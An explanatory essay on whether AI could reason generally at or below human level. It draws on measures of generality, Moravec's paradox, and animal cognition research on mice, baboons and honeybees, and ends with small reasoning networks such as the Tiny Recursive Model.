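# Could AI stay at or below human level, and would animal-level general reasoning be a breakthrough?

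## What would it mean for a machine to reason generally at less than human level?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people and animals do with their minds, such as recognising an object, planning a route or proving a theorem. The dominant systems today are language models, which are neural networks (very large webs of adjustable numbers) that learn to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model attempts a problem, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, compares those steps to the working tape of a computer, which holds its partial results.

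Could machines of this kind stay at or below human level? Would a machine that reasoned only as well as a rat or a squirrel, but flexibly and about unfamiliar things, be a major advance? Both answers depend on what "level" means. Most people who use the word picture a ladder, with insects near the bottom, then mice, monkeys and people, and room above. "Human level" then means the level of a typical adult across the range of cognitive tasks.

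### The ladder from insect to human

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the ladder to forecast how robots would progress. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) likened factory machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best computer-controlled robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he estimated the computing power needed at each level, starting from the retina. Its image-processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and detects edges and motion about ten million times per second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). A human brain weighs 75,000 times as much as that circuitry, so he estimated that matching it would take roughly 100 million MIPS. He put a lizard at 5,000 MIPS, a mouse at 100,000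 and a monkey at five million, and he expected lizard-like robots by 2010 and human-like ones by 2040.

The mouse level mattered to him because learning began there. His lizard-like robot would handle only the situations that its programmers had foreseen. The mouse-like one would learn by reinforcement. Its software would produce a positive signal when the robot worked fast or kept its batteries charged and a negative signal when it hit or broke something, and the robot would slowly come to favour actions that had gone well.

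Debates about AI risk use a similar ladder. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and a long stretch to their right. He wanted to show that differences between humans take up little of the possible range of intelligence. Moravec focused on hardware and Yudkowsky on the design of minds, but in both pictures an improving machine passes the level of a mouse before it reaches that of a mathematician.

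Machines have not gained abilities in that order. As of late 2026, the strongest language models beat experts at much of mathematics and coding but still make mistakes that few adults would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI systems also struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably and to do fine work with hands. A system can therefore fall short of human level overall and still be far above it at some things.

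### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted in 4o4-ai's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that a one-year-old's ability to see and move around was very hard, perhaps impossible, to reproduce in a machine. Moravec's paradox is that what people find hard tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

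Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. The ancestors of humans had to find food, escape predators, mate and protect their young, and hundreds of millions of years of selection made their brains very good at recognition and navigation. Arithmetic did nothing for survival. People do sums by picturing digits as complicated shapes, and Moravec estimated that this takes hundreds of billions of neurons several minutes, when a few hundred suitably wired neurons could do the same work in milliseconds. A task feels hard, he argues, when evolution did not equip us for it, so the feeling is a poor guide to how much computation the task needs. By his estimate, a personal computer of 1999 could calculate millions of times faster than a person but had less computing power than a goldfish's brain, which weighs a tenth of a gram.

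Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he objects that nobody has tested it empirically, that it does not predict which problems will be easy or hard for AI, and that the evolutionary story is dubious. He thinks it reflects which problems AI researchers consider worth working on. This worry about selection is serious, because if researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and tasks that are hopeless for both, the remaining tasks will tend to be easy for one and hard for the other, whether or not that pattern holds for tasks in general.

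The paradox, then, has little support as a law. But a few clear cases are enough to show that tasks that are harder for people need not be harder for machines. This is a problem for the ladder, because if a machine can do a "higher" task without being able to do a "lower" one, we can't infer from its rung what it can do.

### Strange intelligence, and the chimpanzee reply

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, want to drop the ladder. Part of their case is that the human level shifts, since people regarded chess as a summit of intellect until machines mastered it. The choice of humans as the standard is also arguably unprincipled, because apes presumably have general intelligence too.

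Their more damaging argument is that a single score for general reasoning depends on which tasks are counted and how they are weighted. Suppose someone lists every type of cognitive task, decides how much each type counts, measures a system on all of them and combines the results into a score of 3.56. Another list with other weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different number, and nothing in the world settles which is right. Finding a single capacity beneath all the tasks might avoid this problem, but an intelligence test can't be assumed to measure one in a machine. People's scores on these tests may well go along with a wider set of abilities, but any such correlation is a fact about humans. Language models already score above the human average, and no sensible person infers that they have the rest of a person's abilities.

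Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. No being succeeds everywhere. Humans cannot detect electrical fields in water, hover in place, or survive long in the deep sea. Human intelligence is "familiar" to humans, a dog's is fairly familiar, and an octopus's is less so. An AI system's is "strange" because it mixes superhuman and subhuman skills in a pattern that no animal has. A ridiculous error therefore does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than falling for an optical illusion proves that a person lacks it. Nor does a brilliant result on one kind of test prove that the system has broad ability.

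The obvious reply is that some minds are plainly more capable than others. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that intelligence is not a single quantity but points out that humans reached the moon and far surpass chimpanzees. It argues that a similar gap could open between machines and humans.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves allow that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A ranking holds if nearly every way of weighting the tasks gives the same result, as it does when humans are compared with chimpanzees. It doesn't hold if changing the weights reverses it, as happens when a language model is compared with a squirrel. The model does better on every task made of text, but the squirrel does better at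 leaping between branches it has never seen and recovering its stored food through the winter.

### Capability and generality

One option is to replace the single score with two. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke and colleagues (2021) measure how difficult a task a system can manage separately from how consistently it succeeds at tasks up to that difficulty. They ask whether a system could be general without being very intelligent, such as an assistant that does a wide range of tasks, but only simple ones. Their measures can describe such a machine, which has no place on the ladder.

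They compare two agents that each attempt six tasks of four problems and solve 15 of the 24. The first agent looks more general because it gets something right on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. But when the problems are sorted by difficulty, the second looks more general. It solves the easy problems consistently and fails only as they get harder, while the first misses problems at every level of difficulty because it can't solve any in one whole domain. They conclude that generality should mean solving the whole range of tasks up to some difficulty.

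To make this exact, write h for the difficulty of a task and ψ(h) for the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system solves. Plotted against h, this gives a curve that usually starts high and falls. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Capability comes out in the same units as difficulty. The next quantity, M, weights each success by how hard the task was:

M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh

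Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves. For a system that solves everything up to a limit and nothing past it, this average is exactly half of Ψ. If some successes lie further out, with gaps among the easier tasks, the average rises above half. The spread, S, captures the excess:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, so a system with no spread has unlimited generality.

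Suppose agent A solves every task up to difficulty 3 and none beyond. Its capability is 3, and M is the integral of h from 0 to 3, or 4.5, so S = √(9 − 9) = 0 and its generality is unlimited. Now suppose agent B solves 60% of tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. Its capability is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and M is 0.6 × 50 = 30, so S = √(60 − 36), or about 4.9, and its generality is about 0.2.

B is twice as capable as A, but A is far more general. B will sometimes solve a problem of difficulty 9, which A never could, but it will also fail four in ten of the most trivial ones. A's generality matters in practice because it makes A predictable. If a perfectly general agent solves one task, it solves every easier task as well, so a user who knows its limit knows which tasks to trust it with. A user can't infer from B's success on one task that it will solve an easier one.

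A machine that reasoned generally at less than human level would have a curve like Agent A's. On this account, a low limit does not make an agent less general, so the machine's limit could be well below a person's. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described large language models as "reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks". By that description, the models of that time were closer to A than anyone would say their successors are.

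### What the measures found in people, animals and machines

The paper applies the two measures to existing results from a wide mix of subjects. It also uses a normalised generality, which runs from −1 to +1, to compare tests with different scales of difficulty. A system like Agent A scores +1. One like Agent B, whose success is unrelated to difficulty, scores 0. A negative score means that a system does worse on the easy tasks than on the hard ones. Here are six of the paper's cases.

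| Test | Subjects | Basis for difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | Structure of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the pattern | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |
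| Physical cognition | 53 orangutans | Ranks within the group | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | A reference distribution of scores | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The paper concludes that, overall, humans tend to be more general than other animals and than the AI systems of the time. In one test, the solver had to continue a sequence of letters. Two of the programs looked only for arithmetic progressions. They solved some difficult series and reached high capability, but they failed simple series built on any other pattern and were less general than most people. In object recognition, humans and macaques did consistently well on the least distorted images, but none of the six neural networks did.

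One exception was a set of 140 experiments in which people and simple reinforcement-learning programs had similar capability, but the programs were more general. The programs used Q-learning, an elementary method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. They are not more intelligent than people overall, so the result shows that generality does not require sophistication, at least within one narrow kind of test.

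The last column bears on an old hypothesis in psychology, Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which holds that general ability shows itself less strongly in more able groups. If something similar held for these measures, greater capability would come with less generality. In nearly all cases it did not. The one large positive figure, 0.92 for object recognition, deserves little weight because the paper suggests that the narrow range of difficulties in that experiment may have produced it.

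### Whose difficulty?

The figures in the table can't be compared directly, because the researchers defined difficulty in different ways, so they don't show that orangutans are more general than people who solve mazes. For the mazes and the odours, the researchers based difficulty on the task itself, whereas for the orangutans they based it on how the orangutans scored. Using the scores partly builds in the result, because if an easy task is one that most of the group manages, the group will generally do better at easy tasks.

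A low generality score can always mean either that the subject performs unevenly or that the measure of difficulty is wrong. In the rat experiment, a rat had to tell a new odour from up to 72 it had already met, and difficulty was measured by the number of odours to remember. Most rats came out close to the flat curve of Agent B. That could mean that rats are erratic, but it could equally mean that the number of odours isn't what makes the task hard for them. The paper presents the low score partly as a reason to doubt that memory load governs performance at all.

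A cleaner demonstration compared 419 programs that sorted 150 iris flowers into species. When difficulty was measured by how many of the ten flowers most similar to a given flower belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. The most general program became a support vector machine, which uses a quite different technique, when difficulty was measured by the length of the chain of yes-or-no conditions needed to classify a flower. The most capable program also changed, even though both comparisons used the same programs, flowers and answers.

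*On the Measure of a Model (2025)* adopts the curve and its spread. It argues that evaluation needs only generality, and that a hidden quantity called "intelligence" adds nothing to the observable curve. It ties difficulty to the resources a task requires, but those resources depend on the solver. A squirrel's brain judges a leap with little effort and cannot do long division at all, while a computer needs less computation for long division than for judging a leap. Choosing the difficulty measure h therefore still involves the weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to.

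Hernández-Orallo tried in October 2026 to fix difficulty without reference to anyone's test scores. His problems are sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, the first letters of the chemical elements in order, and the model must give the next five terms. To set the difficulty he takes a small language model as a reference machine and searches for the cheapest hint that lets it continue the sequence correctly. The difficulty, in bits, is the information in the hint given the visible terms, plus the logarithm of the number of steps that the reference machine then runs:

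difficulty = min [cost of hint + log₂(number of steps)]

The search for a cheapest hint is only approximate, so the figure is an upper estimate.

He gave 51 such problems to twelve language models, and their success rate fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted curve drops from two-thirds correct to one-third between 129 and 190 bits. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, it does so between 69 and 105 bits. The stronger model solves much harder problems and declines over a wider range, but relative to the difficulty each model can handle, the two curves are about equally steep. On this test, at least, current language models do not look like Agent B, because they fail more or less where the measure predicts.

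That may not show much about their generality, because all the problems are sequences and most draw on English-language culture, both of which suit a language model. The difficulty scale also depends on the reference machine. When Hernández-Orallo used a smaller one from the same family, the point at which GPT-5.6 Sol fell below two-thirds moved from 129 bits to 194, beyond the hardest problem that the smaller machine could certify. And because the reference machine is itself a language model, the scale is of little use for measuring a rat's reasoning.

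### Breadth, and the ability to learn

Many writers on AI use "generality" in a second sense, to mean breadth. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use it to mean an agent's ability to work across different roles, contexts and tasks. They distinguish five grades, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists as mastery of a single speciality, of one family of related tasks, of several families, of most human cognitive domains, and of all human cognitive tasks. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it cannot describe a machine that is general below human level, because its top grade is defined as human ability. A machine with all of a squirrel's abilities would score badly because it could not do tasks such as algebra. By the difficulty-based measure, it could be fully general at its own level, so that measure is the better guide to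 what "general but below human" could mean.

Neither sense yet covers learning. The results in the table measure skills that the subjects already had on the day of the test, and a machine could produce a steep curve like Agent A's by storing an answer to every easy task. To reason generally, a system must also learn and solve unfamiliar problems across many domains, including ones for which nobody built or trained it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to measuring this with the same curve. The tasks along the axis would then be things to learn, and their difficulty would depend on how much exploration or instruction the learner gets and on which earlier skills the new one needs. They describe working this out as a research programme for years to come, and give the example of an animal looking for food, which must first be able to recognise food. A system that could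 find the food in a test arena but could not tell food from anything else would not count as a generalist in this sense.

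## Does general reasoning depend on the number or scale of a system's concepts?

To find food in a strange place, an animal needs a concept of food as well as memories of particular things it has eaten. A concept is an internal representation that groups different things and lets the animal apply what it learned about one of them to another. People have an enormous number of concepts, some as abstract as debt or gravity, and large brains to hold them. But this does not by itself show that general reasoning requires so many concepts or such a large brain, or that a system with only as many concepts as a rat could not reason generally.

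That conclusion combines three claims. The first is that a general reasoner needs many concepts. The second is that it needs large-scale concepts, meaning ones that are abstract or that cover long stretches of space and time. The third is that it needs a large brain or network to hold them. Any of these could be true without the others. A system could hold millions of concrete concepts and hardly any abstract ones, and a very small system could hold one concept that applies to almost everything. If all three claims were true, a machine with the general reasoning of a squirrel would be close to a contradiction.

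### The threshold view

Some writers think that general reasoning starts with humans. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to create new explanations and, given enough time and memory, to explain anything that can be explained. He compares this with systems for writing numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers grow, but ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number. On his account, a small change made for some local purpose can turn a limited system into a universal one, with no partly universal stage in between. This implies that animals don't explain anything at all, rather than explaining less well than people do.

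Thane Ruthenis, who writes about how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, makes a similar case about machines. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. It compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computing system run any program that any other computer can run. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness can't make up the difference by being faster.

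Ruthenis argues from how people use abstraction. A person can model almost anything with a definite structure and then treat the whole model as a single new thing, as when a long series of chess moves becomes a strategy or a mass of traders becomes a market. The new thing follows different rules from its parts, as a ball does from its particles. The world is too big to fit in any agent's mind, so an agent has to work with such summaries, and it can't know in advance what rules the next one will follow. Unless it can model anything it encounters, it will eventually get stuck. People also run out of memory and patience, but he treats these as limits of quantity, which pen and paper can ease.

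On this view, general reasoning does not depend on having a large number of concepts. Ruthenis thinks that language models already contain nearly every abstraction known to people and still lack general intelligence. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although its training data almost certainly never used that string as a variable. He suggests that training has built a slot for variable names and, at higher levels, slots for types of equation and whole styles of mathematical reasoning. In his view, the model can fill these slots but cannot build new ones, and with enough slots it becomes very hard to find a problem that exposes this limitation. In 2023 he also cited the models' stale ideas and lack of scientific breakthroughs, but this evidence is weaker now that their successors beat experts at much of mathematics.

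A commenter below the post replied that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. One of the commenter's examples, Rule 110, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell changes colour according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits in a table of eight lines, yet with enough cells and time it can carry out any computation. If general reasoning has a threshold of that kind, animals may have crossed it long ago, and so may the neural networks of the 1990s. The differences between a person and a mouse would then be memory, better methods and accumulated knowledge, all of which come in degrees.

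Ruthenis answered that planning with a new concept takes more than being able to represent it. Suppose someone completely forgets tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing. They will see that the centre square is valuable without trial and error. He granted that animals might have the same general algorithm and run it on less impressive content. But he argued that animals don't learn this way. An animal that tries a new fruit learns what the fruit is and whether it is good in a single act. The commenter objected that nobody can explain a game to an animal without language, so the tic-tac-toe example tests for language and culture at least as much as for reasoning.

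Ruthenis makes a large concession by granting that animals might have the algorithm. Turing-completeness shows that an ability can have a threshold, but not where the threshold lies. If mice are above it, general reasoning below human level is common. Even in the original post, Ruthenis describes a "weak" general intelligence, a machine whose general component has little computing power and usually gives way to instinct. He expects such a machine to be hard to notice, because it would behave almost exactly like one without the component.

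The opposite view is that generality comes in degrees. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares Deep Blue, which could play only chess, with the methods behind AlphaGo, which learned Go and, in later variants, chess and Atari games. Neither could fetch milk from a shop, but AlphaGo's methods were more general. The page recommends judging generality by how much a system can learn, but says that nobody has a mature theory of it.

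It also compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises a route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual trips, but Beth can drive anywhere. A town with 20 places worth visiting has 190 pairs of places, so Alice could need 190 routes to do what Beth does with one map. Beth is the more general navigator despite having fewer representations, which counts against the claim about number. But her map covers the whole town, while each of Alice's routes is local, which supports the claim about scale.

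### Relations between relations

Perhaps the threshold lies in one type of abstract concept. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that other animals perceive relations between things and act on them, but that only humans reason about relations between relations. A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues argue that without this ability, an animal can't draw analogies between things that look different or explain events by unobservable causes, such as gravity or another creature's beliefs. They describe the difference in terms of how closely a mind approximates a physical symbol system, which is roughly a device that manipulates symbols by rule, whatever the symbols stand for.

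Several animals pass tests that seem to refute this. In a same-different test, the animal gives one response when two items match and another when they don't. In a harder version, called relational matching, an animal shown a matching pair such as AA must choose BB over CD, and one shown a non-matching pair such as EF must choose GH over JJ. Parrots, dolphins, baboons and pigeons have passed the basic test. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed the harder one with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed it with larger arrays of items.

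Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass both without any concept of sameness. It would only have to judge how varied a display looks and then pick the display that looks about equally varied. Edward Wasserman, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, and his collaborators measured variety by Shannon's entropy. If a share p of the icons in a display belongs to each type, the entropy in bits is

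H = −Σ p log₂ p

Identical icons have an entropy of 0, whether there are two or sixteen of them. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit. An animal that judges by variety should therefore do well with large displays. With small ones, it should still recognise "same" but have trouble recognising "different".

Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in 2001, in an experiment that Penn and colleagues describe. Two baboons and two people learned relational matching with arrays of 16 icons, and both species applied the rule to new icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons dropped to chance when the two icons were different, but did as well as ever when they were the same.

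Two baboons are a small sample, and variety can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, baboons learned to treat two objects as "same" if they shared a history, for instance if the baboon had eaten both. The entropy of a picture does not predict that result. Penn and colleagues accept that animals can learn sophisticated rules that go beyond any particular visual cue, but they deny that an animal can use the relation itself in new inferences.

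Other researchers proposed different reasons for the gap between human and animal minds. Thomas Suddendorf, in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), argued that the gap looks sharp because our closest hominid relatives have died out, and that it was too early to trace it to a single trait. Wasserman, in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), suggested that animals might show more relational thought if they had the early experiences, not yet identified, that lead to it in children. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asked whether the gap is a product of external symbol systems. If upbringing or symbols account for much of the gap, the comparison is between educated people and uneducated animals, and it reveals less about what their brains could do.

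Even if Penn and colleagues are right that human reasoning depends on a kind of abstract concept that animals lack, general reasoning might handle many problems without concepts of that kind. A rat finding its way round a new obstacle, or a squirrel judging an unfamiliar gap, doesn't need an analogy between nests and doghouses.

### General intelligence in mice and apes

Whether any animal reasons across domains is a separate question, and *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence. The rival hypothesis is that an animal's mind is a set of specialised mechanisms. The digging wasp, for example, measures a hole before putting a larva and some prey inside, and if it is interrupted, it has to restart the whole sequence. A species that stores food may likewise have an excellent memory for places and no special talent for anything else.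 If a mouse's mind consisted entirely of such mechanisms, there would be no particular reason to expect a mouse that is good at mazes to be good at telling odours apart.

People who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what a set of scores has in common, yields a general factor called g, which typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores. A similar factor accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in most of the mouse and rat studies that Burkart and colleagues collected.

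A typical set of tests for mice covers fear conditioning, learning to avoid something unpleasant, finding a path through a maze, telling odours apart, and navigating in water. Matzel and colleagues gave such a set to 56 mice in 2003 and found a general factor that explained 38% of the variation. Their later work found that fearfulness, stress and physical fitness did not explain this factor. In 2012, Wass and colleagues found that a mouse's general score predicted how well it worked out an efficient way to search a complex maze. The score also predicted how well the mouse made a simple deduction, inferring the meaning of an unfamiliar item by ruling out the familiar ones. Other experimenters raised the general score by training the animals' working memory, which keeps information available during a task.

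Not every study agrees. Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice in 2003 and found no general factor. Locurto and Scanlon had earlier found one, but warned against reading much into it because most of their tasks were spatial. The results for apes are mixed too. Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tests of physical and social understanding to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children, and the results did not fit a general factor in any of the three groups. Nobody concludes from this that children lack general intelligence, so it is poor evidence that chimpanzees lack it. Hopkins and colleagues later gave 13 of those tests, slightly modified, to 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor, which held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

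Burkart and colleagues warn that the statistical factor g is not necessarily the ability to reason flexibly, and that primate studies in particular have done little to show that the two coincide. They also discuss a model by van der Maas and colleagues in which separate abilities help one another develop, so that scores rise together without any single capacity behind them. Also, g describes only how the members of a species differ, so if every mouse reasoned equally well, there would be no g, however good their reasoning was.

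The link with exclusion and search in mice is therefore better evidence than the percentages. It suggests that mice have some learning ability that serves several kinds of problem, even though they have no language and no human abstract concepts. That is hard to reconcile with a threshold at the human level, unless the threshold applies only to the analogies and hidden causes that Penn and colleagues have in mind.

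### "Same" and "different" in a honeybee

A honeybee is a better test of the claim about size than a mouse, which still has a mammal's brain. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a worker bee's brain is about one cubic millimetre in volume and contains about 810,000 neurons, about 430,000 of them in the parts that process vision. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly a hundred thousand times as many.

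In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported that bees can learn the relations "same" and "different". Giurfa (2021) describes the experiments in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*. A bee flew into a Y-shaped maze and passed a sample at the entrance, such as a blue disc. It then chose between two arms, one marked blue and the other yellow, and found sugar water only in the arm that matched the sample. The sample varied between blue and yellow, and the reward between the left and right arms, so always choosing blue or always turning left would not have worked. A second group of bees did the same task with vertical and horizontal black-and-white gratings.

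After 60 trials, the experimenters swapped the materials, so bees trained on colours saw gratings for the first time and bees trained on gratings saw colours. The bees got no reward in these tests, so they could not learn the new materials during testing. Both groups tended to choose the arm that matched the sample. Bees could also apply the rule from odours to colours, and others learned to choose whatever differed from the sample.

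Later accounts differ on how well the bees did. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, a review, states that they learned easily and transferred the rule perfectly. Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, report an average of around 75% correct, where guessing would give 50%. They add that a bee can learn to link a smell or a sight with a reward in three trials, but needed 60 for this task. The bees had learned something that applied to new materials, but slowly and imperfectly.

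In later experiments, bees learned other relations, including matching displays by the number of items. They could match two or three items when the colours, shapes and arrangement all changed, but began to fail at four. *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees* reports that bees also learned to choose the larger or the smaller of two shapes and applied the rule to new shapes and colours. An animal that fully grasped an order would know that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. The same paper notes that bees manage this only in part, because the item that most recently brought a reward distorts their choices.

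### What the bees may be doing instead

Giurfa rejects an early proposal that the results reflect flower constancy, a foraging bee's habit of keeping to one species of flower while that species provides a reward. A bee that sticks with whatever it has just seen would appear to understand "same". Giurfa argues that the habit depends on a reward from the flower, and the sample in the maze gives none. Flower constancy also could not explain how bees learn to choose the stimulus that is different.

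Cope and colleagues propose a better candidate, a circuit modelled on the mushroom bodies, the regions of a bee's brain that combine information from different senses. Neurons there respond up to 50% less strongly when a stimulus returns within a few minutes. In the model, a separate group of inhibitory neurons adds up this activity and fires only when the total is high, which happens when the stimulus has not appeared in the last few minutes. These inhibitory neurons act on others that trigger the "go" response.

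Learning adjusts that one connection. When the rule is "choose the same" and the model bee goes to the fresh stimulus and finds no sugar, the connection strengthens. Fresh stimuli then suppress "go", and the bee ends up at the repeated one. When the rule is "choose the different", the bee finds sugar at the fresh stimulus, the connection weakens, and the bee comes to prefer fresh stimuli. None of this depends on what the stimulus is, so the rule carries over to a grating as soon as the bee sees one. The model reproduces the learning curves and the transfer of real bees.

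Giurfa argues that this is a concept of sameness, because bees that meet the criteria used for vertebrates deserve the same description. In his view, simple circuits explain how a small brain can hold a concept. The ability does fit the broad definition, since the bees group different things and apply what they learned with one to another, but it is very limited. In the maze, a bee remembers the sample for only about five seconds, and it can't use a signal that means "seen just now" to compare two things it met yesterday. Penn and colleagues make much the same complaint about the baboons. The circuit also has no obvious way to match displays by number, because two displays of three items that differ in colour and shape both register as new.

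The case of "above" and "below" is more damaging. An earlier experiment had reported that bees could learn to choose patterns with any shape above a cross (or, for other bees, below it). Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, repeated the experiment and filmed the bees at 120 frames per second. Eight of their 19 bees failed to learn the task, whereas the original experiment reported that all its bees succeeded. The successful bees averaged 66% correct over the last ten training trials, and most of them flew up close and scanned only the bottom half of the pattern before deciding. If the rewarded pattern always has a cross at the bottom, a bee can succeed by checking for a cross there, without comparing two positions.

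Guiraud and colleagues found one bee that might have learned the relation itself. In their pilot videos, bees briefly touched the feeders with their antennae as they flew past. This could have revealed where the sugar was, so the team redesigned the feeders. A computer model described in *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors* also suggests that very simple circuits could account for how bees tell apart the bar patterns that experimenters often use.

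The claim about size now looks weak, at least for single relations. A brain with under a million neurons can learn a rule that holds across colours, gratings and smells. But the bees learned one rule at a time over dozens of trials, and often seem to have used a simple shortcut. An animal can have several such abstract rules without being able to combine them to solve a new problem.

### What larger brains add

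Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argue in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009) that large animals have bigger brains partly because they need larger neurons, and that bigger brains, some with billions of neurons, mostly contain more copies of the same circuits. The extra copies give sharper senses, finer detail, more parallel processing and more room for memories. Chittka and Niven doubt that these gains alone produce new kinds of ability, and suspect that how a brain divides up its work and connects its parts matters more. The smallest insects partly support this view. *Arthropod spatial cognition* describes wasps and beetles with about 10,000 brain cells or fewer that still fly, mate and search for hosts.

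Extra memory helps a reasoner considerably, though, even if it adds only capacity and no new kind of ability. A creature that can keep four things in mind can compare plans that a creature with room for two cannot. Some direct evidence comes from rats, in which the general factor correlated with brain weight. However, Burkart and colleagues note that brain sizes in that sample differed because of prenatal exposure to a chemical that stunts the brain. The correlation may therefore show that damage impairs learning rather than that a larger healthy brain improves it.

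### Small networks

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because their builders can choose both a network's size and what it is trained on. In an early example, *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li had larger language models write many short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands, then trained small models on them. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote fluent and largely consistent stories several paragraphs long. Models more than ten times as large, trained on ordinary web text, often could not write such stories.

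The experiment is old by the field's standards, and stories for toddlers require only a little reasoning, such as knowing that a tired child goes to bed. But a far smaller network could write coherently when Eldan and Li narrowed the range of subjects, which suggested that an ordinary model uses much of its size to cover a wide range.

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed taking this much further with a "cognitive core", a model of perhaps a few billion parameters that drops as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible but keeps the ability to think. It would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that memorised text may hold language models back, and that people benefit from poor memories because they are forced to find general patterns. If such a core worked, a system could reason well with few stored facts. But this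 is a proposal and a forecast, so it isn't yet evidence that reasoning and knowledge can be separated so cleanly.

Some experiments suggest that reasoning ability is partly separate from the capacity to memorise. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi and colleagues, 2025) tested networks with few layers that ran the same layers repeatedly. On artificial reasoning problems such as long addition, these looped networks nearly matched much deeper ones that had many times as many parameters. As language models, they were comparatively strong at reasoning because of the extra steps of computation, but worse at memorising because they had fewer parameters.

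The Tiny Recursive Model uses the same idea and is smaller still, with two layers and 7 million parameters. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, introduced it in *Less is More* (2025). The model stores the puzzle, its current answer and a scratchpad of intermediate numbers. It revises the scratchpad several times, uses that to revise the answer, and repeats. Adding layers made it worse, because the larger network fitted the training examples too closely.

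She tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model scored about 45% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and about 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Both scores beat those of several leading language models of the time, which had thousands of times as many parameters. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 40% and 6%.

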